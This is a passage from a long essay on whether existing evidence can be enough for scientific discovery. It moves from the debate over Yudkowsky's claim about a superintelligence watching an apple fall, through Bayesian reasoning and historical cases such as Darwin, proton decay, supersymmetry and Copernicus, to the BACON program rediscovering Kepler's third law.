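A much greater intelligence might complete the list easily. Yudkowsky imagines this in *That Alien Message* (2008), which is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one a second, and the flickers encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits that takes a month and a half to arrive. A second picture follows ten years later, then a third. From these three, physicists infer a five-dimensional space and the laws by which objects move in it. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

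Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". Showing acceleration takes at least three frames, since two give only a speed. He adds that one frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

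Yudkowsky accepts that the available information limits what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. His standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives shorter ones more weight, and reweights them all as data arrive. No real machine could carry it out. He argues that human science falls so far short of this ideal that the limit still leaves room to learn much more from the same evidence.

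In a long rebuttal published in 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. It might infer solid objects in three dimensions from two views of a slightly rotated apple, and acceleration from three. Further images soon add much less, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty. More pixels don't help either if they carry no relevant information, so a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a tiny one.

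According to titotal, the machine could not infer even Newton's law of gravity. The law implies that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 0.1 kilograms each and are half a metre apart, each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared. (titotal gives a figure about ten times too small, which does not affect the argument.) In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that an object outside the picture is some 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as anything in it. Simpler explanations would be that the floor attracts things or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

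The spaceship is equivalent to Einstein's accelerating box, so no experiment in a small enough room could rule it out. In a larger room, one could look for gravity weakening with height. But near the ground it weakens by only about three parts in ten million per metre, so the frames would not show that the force depends on distance, let alone on the square of the distance.

General relativity differs even less from Newton's theory. The usual measure of the difference, at a distance *r* from a body of mass *M*, is

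*GM*/(*rc*<sup>2</sup>)

At the Earth's surface this is

(6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 5.97 × 10<sup>24</sup>) / (6.37 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Three frames from a webcam that records 30 a second span a fifteenth of a second. A dropped apple falls 2.2 centimetres in that time, and a correction of 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> would change that distance by about 15 picometres, a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera is more than sixty million times too coarse to detect the change. Even a perfect camera might not help, because a correction this uniform would look like a very slightly different strength of gravity, and the machine has no other way to determine how strong gravity is.

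For the Sun's gravity at Mercury's distance, the same formula gives 2.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, less than forty times as large. Mercury was informative because the effect builds up over hundreds of orbits and astronomers had timed the planet precisely for 150 years. With precise enough instruments, physicists can also detect relativity over short distances. In 2010 a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used two of the most precise clocks then in existence to show that a clock runs faster when raised by 33 centimetres.

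One commenter on titotal's essay defended Yudkowsky by arguing that measurements fitting Newton's formula would fit general relativity equally well, so the choice would depend on which theory is simpler. Einstein's equations are short, and a mind that knew curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry might find them more natural than Newton's. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and less computation. The commenter objected, fairly, that titotal was confusing how easily a theory can be stated with how easily a programmer can calculate with it.

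titotal then conceded that general relativity might well be the simplest theory for somebody who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the constant speed of light. A machine with three pictures would know none of this. The concession and the qualification both seem right, and they fit the history, since Einstein began his work on gravity from special relativity.

Another commenter argued that general relativity might take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels is about 0.9 megabytes, but most of those bits describe the apple's spots, the lighting and the background. To predict the pixels, a hypothesis must also include the camera, the planet and the apple. Another participant pointed out that these take far more information to describe than the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's own condition about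 correlation applies here, because a megabyte of data about an apple's skin doesn't help to choose between theories of gravity.

A third defence was that apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry on quantum physics, so a machine might work out which laws permit apples. titotal had anticipated this by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that produced the pictures contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that inferred either law from them would have been mistaken.

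### Having a hypothesis and believing it

This dispute is partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would consider general relativity, and that it might rate Newton's theory as more likely.

Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise probabilities, makes the difference exact. For two theories it can be written

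odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one theory / probability under the other)

General relativity and Newton's theory give practically the same probability to every frame of a webcam film of an apple, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose general relativity takes 20 more bits to state than Newton's theory does. Solomonoff induction then starts with odds of about a million to one against general relativity, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million, and the odds stay there however many frames it sees. If general relativity were the shorter theory, it would start ahead and stay ahead because of its length, and the film would still be no evidence for it over Newton's theory.

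An ideal reasoner of this kind has every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, before it sees the first frame. So Yudkowsky's claim is defensible, but it concerns how many hypotheses a superintelligence could keep in mind, not how much it could learn from an apple. His argument in *Einstein's Arrogance* was much stronger, since he said there that Einstein had enough evidence to be confident. Einstein's evidence included centuries of astronomy, which the webcam footage lacks.

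### What made the astronomical record so useful

titotal concludes that observations have to be "fit for purpose", which usually means isolating one variable from the others. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. He needed a delicate balance, balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Kepler and Newton did not have to build anything like this because the solar system already isolates gravity. The Sun contains more than 99.8 per cent of the system's mass, so each planet responds mainly to one body. Space is nearly empty, so friction is negligible.

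An orbit around the Sun takes only six numbers to describe, and Brahe had recorded far more positions of Mars than he needed to determine them. With so few numbers to adjust, a wrong theory soon conflicts with the data. The measurement error was also low. In the 1840s, the gap between Uranus's observed and predicted positions was many times a careful observer's error.

Physical laws also hold everywhere, so measurements made for one purpose can be used for another. Every electron has the same charge and mass, so Dirac could use results on hydrogen from one laboratory and on metals from another. Similarly, Einstein could apply Eötvös's torsion balance results to the Sun.

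Existing evidence is less likely to single out a theory in biology. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and these can form about 200 million pairs, any of which might interact. Which pairs interact may differ between a liver cell and a nerve cell, or between a mouse and a person. This makes Kelly's doubts about the biological literature more plausible than his doubts about physics.

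The contrast does not follow the boundaries between subjects exactly, though. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix of DNA by building models, without doing experiments of their own on the molecule. They relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and others and on Erwin Chargaff's measurements of DNA's chemical composition. DNA is biological, but its structure repeats regularly and has few unknowns, much like a planet's orbit. Plenty of physics has been as hard to predict as biology.

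### Discoveries that began in the laboratory

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiment "has a life of its own". He was opposing the view that thought must always come before experiment, which he attributed to the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig. Hacking accepted that an experimenter needs some ideas about nature and the apparatus, but denied that an experiment is worth doing only if it tests a theory of the thing under study. One of his examples is the astronomer William Herschel, who noticed in 1800 that some of the coloured filters he used to look at the Sun let through more heat than others, and went on to find infrared radiation.

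Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 while testing a theory that turned out to be wrong. X-rays had just been discovered, and he suspected that minerals that glow after exposure to sunlight might give them off. He put uranium salts on wrapped photographic plates in the sun, and the plates darkened. Then the weather turned cloudy, and he left some prepared plates in a drawer. When he developed them, he expected faint images but found strong ones. The uranium had darkened the plates without sunlight, by giving off a new kind of radiation.

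Evidence of radioactivity existed by the 1850s, when Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor reported that uranium salts could mark photographic paper in the dark. In principle, someone could have reasoned from that report, much as someone could have connected Dirac's paper with Curie and Joliot's tracks. But Niépce's result itself came from an experiment, and nothing in the physics of the time would have led anyone to predict it.

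Nobody had reported superconductivity, even in an overlooked paper, before Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911. He had liquefied helium in Leiden in 1908, which let him cool metals to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Physicists disagreed about whether a metal's electrical resistance would fall smoothly at such temperatures, level off because of impurities, or rise as the electrons froze in place. Kamerlingh Onnes found that the resistance of mercury vanished abruptly at about 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Earlier experiments had shown no sign of the effect because no pure element becomes superconducting above 10 kelvin at ordinary pressure, and nobody had been able to cool a metal that far before.

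Hacking also argued that experimenters often create phenomena that did not exist in a pure form until someone built the apparatus. This seems to limit what existing evidence can show more firmly than noise or the number of variables does. A better reasoner can learn more from noisy data, but may learn nothing about an effect from data collected under conditions where it never occurs.

The known laws might still imply the effect, as they probably did with superconductivity. Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were "completely known", but that they led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Describing the spins of 300 electrons exactly can take 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists had the laws and the laboratory results for decades before John Bardeen,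 Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957. In cases like this, the evidence can be enough to determine the answer even though nobody can work it out.

The discovery of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986 went against what theory had led most physicists to expect. No known material then superconducted above 23 kelvin, and many physicists doubted that any could do so much above 30. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity up to about 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper oxide. Most such ceramics hardly conduct at all. Within a year other teams had reached 93 kelvin in a related compound, one of the family now called cuprates.

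Bednorz and Müller used both theory and existing evidence. They had an idea about which oxides to try, and Bednorz had read a paper by French chemists who had made a similar compound and measured its conductivity, but only down to −100 °C (173 K). Those measurements helped Bednorz decide where to look, but he could not have predicted from them what he would find. After forty years of measurements, physicists still do not agree on how the cuprates superconduct.

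### Darwin's evidence

It is harder to say whether existing evidence was enough to single out natural selection. Scientists who reconstruct the past cannot rerun it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about whether this makes underdetermination a bigger or smaller problem for them. Carol Cleland has argued that the problem is often smaller, because a past event leaves many traces and a scientist needs only some of them, while Derek Turner has argued that it is bigger, because time destroys traces and nobody can create new ones.

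The essay *Do It Like Darwin* presents Darwin as a clear counterexample to the claim that experiment is necessary. He took from Charles Lyell's geology the idea that small causes can produce large changes over very long periods. Breeders had shown how much selection could alter dogs and pigeons, and Thomas Malthus had argued that populations outgrow their food supply. Darwin had combined these ideas into a theory by 1838. The essay says that "all the pieces and all the data were lying around", and that he reasoned from existing evidence, or at least could have.

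One commenter objected that Darwin had spent years on HMS *Beagle* collecting evidence, much of it new to science, including the distribution of species on the Galápagos Islands. Another pointed out that Darwin had begun as a geologist, contrary to the author's suggestion that he had simply taken his geology from Lyell. A further objection was that the evidence available before Darwin may have fitted other theories as well or better, and that natural selection stands out in it now because people know the answer.

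In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told Charles Darwin that the mockingbirds he had brought back from different Galápagos islands were separate species. Darwin opened his first notebook on the transformation of species that summer. He had collected the birds before he thought of natural selection, so they were existing evidence when he arrived at the theory in 1838. But he had gathered much of his evidence himself, so his case does not show whether someone could have reached the theory by reading alone.

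There is better evidence than the essay gives that somebody could have proposed the theory without the voyage. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner who grew fruit trees, had never seen the Galápagos, but he described natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on timber for warships. Darwin acknowledged in 1860 that Matthew had anticipated him. Almost nobody had noticed the idea before then, probably because Matthew stated it in a few scattered passages and offered little evidence for it.

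Darwin spent the twenty years after 1838 gathering that support. Much of it already existed in books and in the experience of breeders, to whom he wrote constantly. He also bred pigeons and spent eight years dissecting barnacles, which showed him how much wild species vary. He ran experiments too. His theory required plants to reach remote islands from somewhere else, and botanists doubted that seeds could survive the sea, so he soaked seeds of 87 kinds in salt water for 28 days and found that 64 kinds still germinated.

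Existing evidence was enough to propose natural selection, probably by the 1830s, and it did much to persuade other naturalists after 1859. Showing that selection changes wild populations took longer. On one Galápagos island, Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues measured finches before and after a drought in 1977. The survivors had deeper beaks on average, which helped them crack the large seeds that remained, and their offspring had deeper beaks too.

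Darwin never found out how inheritance works, though useful evidence was in print. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, published in 1866, showed that inherited factors can pass through a generation unchanged instead of blending. Darwin published his own theory of inheritance, pangenesis, two years later, and there is no sign that he read Mendel's paper.

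## Failed predictions and the need for checking

Darwin arrived at pangenesis much as he had arrived at natural selection, by reasoning over what breeders and naturalists already knew, but pangenesis was wrong. People who praise theory-first discovery seldom mention pangenesis, Kepler's nested solids, the predicted planet Vulcan or Einstein's unified field theories. A list of famous discoveries leaves out such failures, so it cannot show how often this kind of reasoning works.

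The idea that whatever the laws of physics allow must exist somewhere helped physicists predict the positron and the Higgs boson. But the historian Kragh (2017) writes in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* that there is a failure for every success, and that the successes are better known because "history is written by the victors". He did not count the cases, so "for every success" is not meant literally.

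One of his examples is Arthur Eddington, who led the 1919 eclipse expedition to Príncipe. In the 1930s Eddington tried to deduce the constants of nature by pure thought, and when measurements contradicted his results, he blamed the measurements. He first derived 136 for ħ*c*/*e*<sup>2</sup>, the quantity in Dirac's argument about monopoles. When experiments pointed to 137, he revised his argument to add one. The modern value is 137.036.

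### Vortex atoms

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid can never break up or die away. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are such vortices in the ether, shaped like smoke rings, which would explain why atoms last. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) quotes a letter in which Thomson told Helmholtz that rings linked like a chain could never separate, so different linkages might make different atoms.

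Many physicists and mathematicians, most of them British, worked on the theory for about twenty years. They hoped to derive spectra, chemical bonds and even gravity from the motion of the fluid. Albert Michelson thought the theory "ought to be true even if it is not". Thomson's collaborator Peter Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject it at once if anyone showed that it could not explain gravity. Nobody derived gravity from the theory or proved that this was impossible, and supporters said that the mathematics was hard and needed more time.

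Kragh sees the theory's flexibility as its main weakness. In principle it could account for the spectrum and atomic weight of chlorine, but it could have accounted just as well for a different spectrum and weight. It also needed at least 63 kinds of ring and did not explain what had set them spinning. Thomson eventually abandoned the theory because he could not show that the rings were stable. The discoveries of the electron in 1897 and the nucleus in 1911 then showed that atoms are nothing like smoke rings.

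### Proton decay

The simplest grand unified theory was far easier to test. By 1974 physicists had separate theories of electromagnetism, the weak force (which causes some kinds of radioactivity) and the strong force (which binds quarks into protons). Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that all three are parts of a single force, described by a mathematical group called SU(5). Their theory explained why the charges of the electron and the proton are exactly opposite.

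The three separate theories have 12 force-carrying particles between them, and SU(5) has 24. The extra ones, called X bosons, can turn quarks into particles such as positrons, so protons should occasionally decay. Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano (2026), in *Grand Unified Theories*, give the proton's lifetime as proportional to

*M*<sup>4</sup>/(α<sup>2</sup>*m*<sup>5</sup>)

where *M* is the mass of the X boson, α the strength of the unified force and *m* the mass of the proton. Making the X boson ten times heavier therefore makes the proton last 10,000 times longer.

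*Fifty years of Yang-Mills Theories* recounts that Georgi, Helen Quinn and Steven Weinberg calculated how the strengths of the three forces change with energy and used the result to predict the proton's lifetime. For the minimal version of SU(5), the predicted lifetime was about 10<sup>30</sup> years, according to *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009).

Experimenters can test for proton lifetimes far longer than the universe's age of about 10<sup>10</sup> years by watching many protons at once. A tonne of water contains about 3.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> protons, so if their average lifetime were 10<sup>30</sup> years, three tonnes would produce about one decay a year. In the 1980s, teams in Ohio and Japan filled underground tanks with thousands of tonnes of water, surrounded it with light detectors and saw no decays. *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* puts the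 longest lifetime that minimal SU(5) could allow, on cautious assumptions, at 10<sup>32</sup> years. By then, experiments had ruled out lifetimes below 1.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> years.

The limit is now higher still. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports on 450,000 tonne-years of data from Super-Kamiokande, a larger detector in Japan. That is equivalent to watching 1.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> protons for a year. If the proton's lifetime were 10<sup>32</sup> years, about 1,500 of them would have decayed. The team found no candidates for the expected decay, into a positron and a neutral pion, and set a lower limit of 2.4 × 10<sup>34</sup> years. Two 2026 papers, *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* by Abe, Abe and colleagues and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, looked for other decays and found nothing beyond the expected background.

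Physicists could tell without a detector that something was wrong with the minimal theory. It implies that the strange-to-down quark mass ratio equals the muon-to-electron mass ratio. The first ratio is about 20 and the second about 200, and physicists had good estimates of both by the late 1970s.

*Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (2024) shows that adding terms to the equations can fix all the theory's known faults at once, but only barely, because the proton would then decay at a rate close to the present limit. *Proton decay and grand unification* argues, however, that the theory stops being predictive once theorists add such terms to correct the masses. Hyper-Kamiokande, the planned successor to Super-Kamiokande, should be able to detect proton decay if the proton's lifetime is no more than about 10<sup>35</sup> years.

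The search did lead to an unplanned discovery. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande team showed that neutrinos have mass, whereas minimal SU(5) makes them massless.

### Supersymmetric particles

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a partner. Its main attraction was that it could explain why the Higgs boson is so light. In the standard theory, quantum effects should make the Higgs enormously heavy unless something cancels them, and the partners would cancel them if they were not too heavy themselves. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, notes that this naturalness argument favoured some partners light enough for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to produce.

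Shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) began taking data, *SUSY Predictions for the LHC* (2009) reviewed the particle masses that best fitted the evidence in two simple versions of supersymmetry. The best fits for the gluino, the partner of the particle that carries the strong force, were about 750 and 600 GeV. (A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) Both were within reach of the LHC's early runs, although the review cautioned that discovery "cannot be 'guaranteed'". It projected that the LHC could eventually find gluinos of up to about 2,500 GeV.

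*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) reviews dozens of searches in collisions that the CMS detector at the LHC recorded from 2015 to 2018. Physicists had greeted the first LHC data with "high expectations", but none of these searches found a significant sign of new particles. In some models, the searches excluded gluinos with masses up to 2,300 to 2,500 GeV, three to four times the best-fit masses of 2009.

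These limits apply to simplified models, in which a particle usually decays in one fixed way. The Particle Data Group's *Supersymmetric model assumptions* (2026) warns readers to treat the limits with extreme care, because they may not hold for realistic models. CMS tested about 500,000 versions of a fuller model with 19 adjustable parameters and did not rule out all of them. In one remaining group, the lightest charged partner weighs less than 1,000 GeV but only about 1 GeV more than the lightest neutral one, so its decays release very little energy.

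The prediction of light, easily found partners has therefore failed. Supersymmetry may still be true, since its equations put no upper limit on the partners' masses. But heavier partners cancel less of the quantum effects on the Higgs, so each search that rules out lighter partners weakens the main reason for expecting them.

### What one good test adds

Nobody knows how often theory-first proposals in science prove right, but mathematicians have begun to measure AI's success rate on mathematical problems. Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that AI had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. The successes looked impressive when people announced them one at a time, but in systematic trials the models of the time had perhaps a 1 or 2 per cent chance of solving any given problem. Mathematicians can check a proof by reasoning alone, which is seldom possible for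 a theory about the world.

An example shows why the rate matters. Suppose scientists make 4,000 proposals, of which one in twenty is true. They first check each proposal by reasoning alone, looking for contradictions and conflicts with known facts. This step keeps 90 per cent of the true proposals and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones. They then put the remaining proposals through one good test, which 95 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones pass.

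| Hypothetical stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| After reasoning | 180 | 380 | 32% |
| After one test | 171 | 19 | 90% |

Reasoning raises the share of true proposals more than sixfold, but two thirds of those that pass are still false because so many of the original proposals were false. For 90 per cent to be true without a test, the scientists would have to let through only 20 false proposals instead of 380. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 19, reasoning multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the test multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the final odds are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

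The result depends on the starting rate, meaning the share of proposals that are true. If half were true, which is roughly Mendeleev's record, reasoning of the same quality would reach 90 per cent on its own. The starting rate is probably higher where known facts constrain a proposal, as they did for eka-silicon, and lower where they do not, as with newtonium.

The quality of the test matters as much. A false theory with adjustable masses, or with mathematics that can always be adapted, will pass far more than 5 per cent of its tests, so a pass is weak evidence for the theory.

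Observers can make mistakes too. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) cites the astronomer Walter Adams, who claimed in 1924 to have confirmed, by studying the companion of the star Sirius, that gravity reddens light as general relativity predicts. His result agreed with Eddington's prediction, but both were only about a quarter of the modern value. The multiplication above assumes that errors in the test are independent of errors in the reasoning, which may not hold when an observer knows what answer the theorists expect.

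### What a single success can prove

A defender of the argument from history can reply that it doesn't matter how often such predictions succeed, because a single exception refutes the claim that discovery requires new evidence. On this view, Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune still counts as a discovery even though he was wrong about Vulcan.

This is right, provided that the success came from reasoning and not from luck. If enough people guess, somebody will be right, so the number of failures affects whether a success counts as an exception. The planets keep close to a single line around the sky, and a random guess along that line would land within 52 arcminutes of Neptune about once in 200 tries. Astronomers had made far fewer than 200 predictions by 1846, so luck alone is a poor explanation for Neptune. Dirac's record is harder to judge. Of the three particles he proposed in 1931, experimenters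 have found the anti-electron and the anti-proton but not the monopole.

The reply fails when someone uses the famous cases as a reason to believe a new, untested proposal. Reasoning has sometimes been enough, but that does not show it is enough this time. In the hypothetical example, a scientist who believed all 560 survivors because 180 of them were true would be wrong about the other 380. The reply also does not help decide how to divide money between theorists and laboratories, because that depends on how often each succeeds and at what cost.

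### The problem of old evidence

Facts that are already known can provide a good test of a theory. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for half a century before general relativity explained it, but the theory could still have given the wrong answer. Yet the standard mathematical account of evidence seems to give such known facts no weight. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out this difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980).

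On that account, evidence *E* supports a theory *T* if learning *E* makes *T* more probable. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(*T* given *E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* given *T*) / P(*E*)

In 1915 astronomers were already sure of Mercury's extra motion, so its probability, P(*E*), was practically 1. P(*E* given *T*) was also 1, because general relativity, *T*, implies that motion. The evidence therefore left the theory's probability unchanged, which apparently means that Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support, though hardly any physicist would accept that.

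One response is to ask how probable the evidence would have been if nobody had observed it yet. A hypothetical rival theory that allowed any advance of Mercury's perihelion from 0 to 100 arcseconds a century with equal probability would have given a one in ten chance to a value in the astronomers' range of 40 to 50. General relativity makes a value in that range nearly certain, so the evidence favours it over the rival by about ten to one. Critics object that nobody can say what physicists would have believed in 1915 had they not known about Mercury's advance, and Einstein might even have kept the *Entwurf* theory. That makes it hard to assign exact probabilities to the theories, but it does not seem to affect the comparison between them.

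Daniel Garber proposed another solution in 1983. Einstein already knew how Mercury moved, but in November 1915 he learned that his equations implied this motion, and that discovery could raise his confidence in the theory. This account fits Einstein well, but it works less well for a student who learns the theory and its consequence for Mercury on the same day, because Mercury's motion is evidence for her too.

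Under either solution, existing evidence can strongly support a theory, and no rule of logic prevents it from establishing one. Neptune came close to being an example. Lalande had recorded it on two nights in May 1795, in slightly different places, and attributed the difference to error. An astronomer with Lalande's manuscripts and Le Verrier's calculation could have argued, without using a telescope, that this "star" was the missing planet. Galle found the planet by telescope before anyone made that argument.

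New observations still have the practical advantage that Lipton described. Nobody in 1919 could suspect Einstein of fitting his equations to the eclipse photographs, but ruling out that he fitted them to Mercury's orbit requires knowing how he derived them.

### String theory without experiments

String theorists have had little help from old or new evidence. Their theory treats particles as vibrations of strings so small that studying them directly would probably take about 10<sup>15</sup> times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists nevertheless have good grounds for trusting it, and he gave three reasons. They have searched hard for alternatives and found none as good. They devised string theory to describe the strong force and then found, unexpectedly, that it included gravity.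 Earlier theories in particle physics that had similar support, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, later passed experimental tests.

Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later expressed the argument about alternatives mathematically. If a problem has few good solutions, physicists are less likely to find a second one, and the one they have is more likely to be right. Failing to find an alternative should therefore raise their confidence in it. The argument holds under its assumptions, but it does not determine how much their confidence should rise. A search can also fail because the alternatives are hard to think of, and Stanford's cases from the history of science suggest that this happens often.

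The cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joseph Silk objected to Dawid's approach in *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), an article in *Nature*. They held that confidence in a theory should rise when observations support it, not when theorists make progress with it. They argued that a mathematical result need not apply to the real world, and that experiments had already refuted elegant theories such as SU(5). They denied that anyone can know a theory has no alternatives, and they feared that a weaker standard would damage public trust in science.

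Supersymmetry is an awkward case for Dawid. Physicists wanted it to protect the Higgs mass, but it also makes the strengths of the three forces almost meet at one energy and supplies a candidate for dark matter. Dawid counts unexpected successes like these in string theory's favour, yet nobody has found a supersymmetric particle.

His appeal to past successes depends on how often theories have succeeded, which in turn depends on which theories one includes. The record of particle physics looks excellent if one counts the Higgs boson, but much worse if one adds minimal SU(5) and light superpartners. Kragh describes an earlier project that tested philosophers' rules about science against sixteen historical cases, and remarks that a different selection would have produced a different result.

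Most string theorists, including Dawid, still rank experiment above every other kind of evidence. His arguments can give string theory some support but cannot establish it. It is also unclear what would count against the theory. Kragh quotes John Schwarz, one of its founders, who wrote in 1998 that he expected supersymmetry to be found but would not abandon string theory if it was absent.

### How long a check can take

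Anyone who insists on observational support, as Ellis and Silk do, has to accept that a true theory may go without it for a very long time. Nicolaus Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543. Tao told Patel that it was less accurate than Ptolemy's, but historians who compare the two usually find them about equally accurate. Either way, an astronomer in 1550 who cared only about predictions had no reason to switch to Copernicus's system.

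The theory also seemed to make a false prediction. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could see this shift. Greek astronomers had faced the same problem when Aristarchus proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC. Copernicus's supporters answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to show. Their answer resembles the claim that superpartners are too heavy to find, but it was correct. Even the nearest star shifts by less than an arcsecond either side of its average position, about a hundredth of what Brahe could have detected.

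In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Kepler's tables of 1627 finally gave better predictions. In 1729 James Bradley announced his discovery of stellar aberration, which was direct evidence that the Earth moves. Friedrich Bessel measured the yearly shift of a nearby star in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus's book.

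Long delays between prediction and confirmation make it harder to estimate how often theory-first predictions are right. In 1600 an astronomer could reasonably have called Copernicus's theory unconfirmed, as physicists now call supersymmetry and magnetic monopoles. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it only in 2012. A count made at any date will therefore miss some true proposals that nobody has yet confirmed.

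The five famous cases had much shorter waits, as the table shows. A check counts as independent here if someone other than the theorist made an observation that could have contradicted the proposal. For special relativity, the table gives the electron measurements that physicists came to trust, not Kaufmann's faulty ones of 1906. The short waits may partly explain why these cases became famous, since people more easily credit a prediction confirmed while they still remember who made it.

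| Theorist | Proposal | First independent check | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | Elliptical orbits and the area law, 1609 | Gassendi sees Mercury cross the Sun, 1631 | 22 |
| Mendeleev | Detailed prediction of eka-aluminium, 1871 | Lecoq discovers gallium, 1875 | 4 |
| Le Verrier | Final position for Neptune, August 1846 | Galle and d'Arrest find it, September 1846 | less than 1 |
| Dirac | Anti-electron, 1931 | Anderson photographs a positron, 1932 | 1 |
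| Einstein | Special relativity, 1905 | Guye and Lavanchy measure fast electrons, 1916 | 11 |
| Einstein | General relativity, 1915 | British teams photograph the eclipse, 1919 | 4 |

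## Machines given the evidence of the past

Researchers can test whether the evidence available in 1600 or 1905 was enough for a discovery by giving that evidence to a machine and seeing what it finds. If the machine reaches the discovery without having learned the answer, reasoning over existing evidence was enough to propose it. Researchers have tried this since the 1970s with tables of numbers, and more recently with large collections of old text.

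### Kepler's third law from two columns

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called BACON, after Francis Bacon, to look for numerical laws. At its simplest it follows three rules:

- If a quantity is nearly the same in every row, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises while the other falls, multiply them.

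The table applies these rules to modern values for the planets' mean distances *a* and periods *T*.

| Planet | *a* | *T* | *a*/*T* | *a*<sup>2</sup>/*T* | *a*<sup>3</sup>/*T*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
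| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.448 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (*a*) and period (*T*) rise together, so the program divides distance by period. The ratio *a*/*T* falls as the distance rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by the distance and gets *a*<sup>2</sup>/*T*. That rises as *a*/*T* falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets *a*<sup>3</sup>/*T*<sup>2</sup>, which is the same for every planet. Kepler had looked for a link between distance and period for 22 years.

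In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the same kind of data without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came close. Qin and Simon recorded the participants as they worked and found that they mostly tried one function after another, much as BACON does. The researchers concluded that the discovery needed only ordinary problem-solving and no special creative process.

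David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the programmers had done the hard part for Simon and Langley's programs. The objection, which Battleday and Gershman (2024) take up in *Artificial intelligence for science*, is that the programmers knew the answer, so they included only the relevant data and arranged it so that simple rules would find the pattern.

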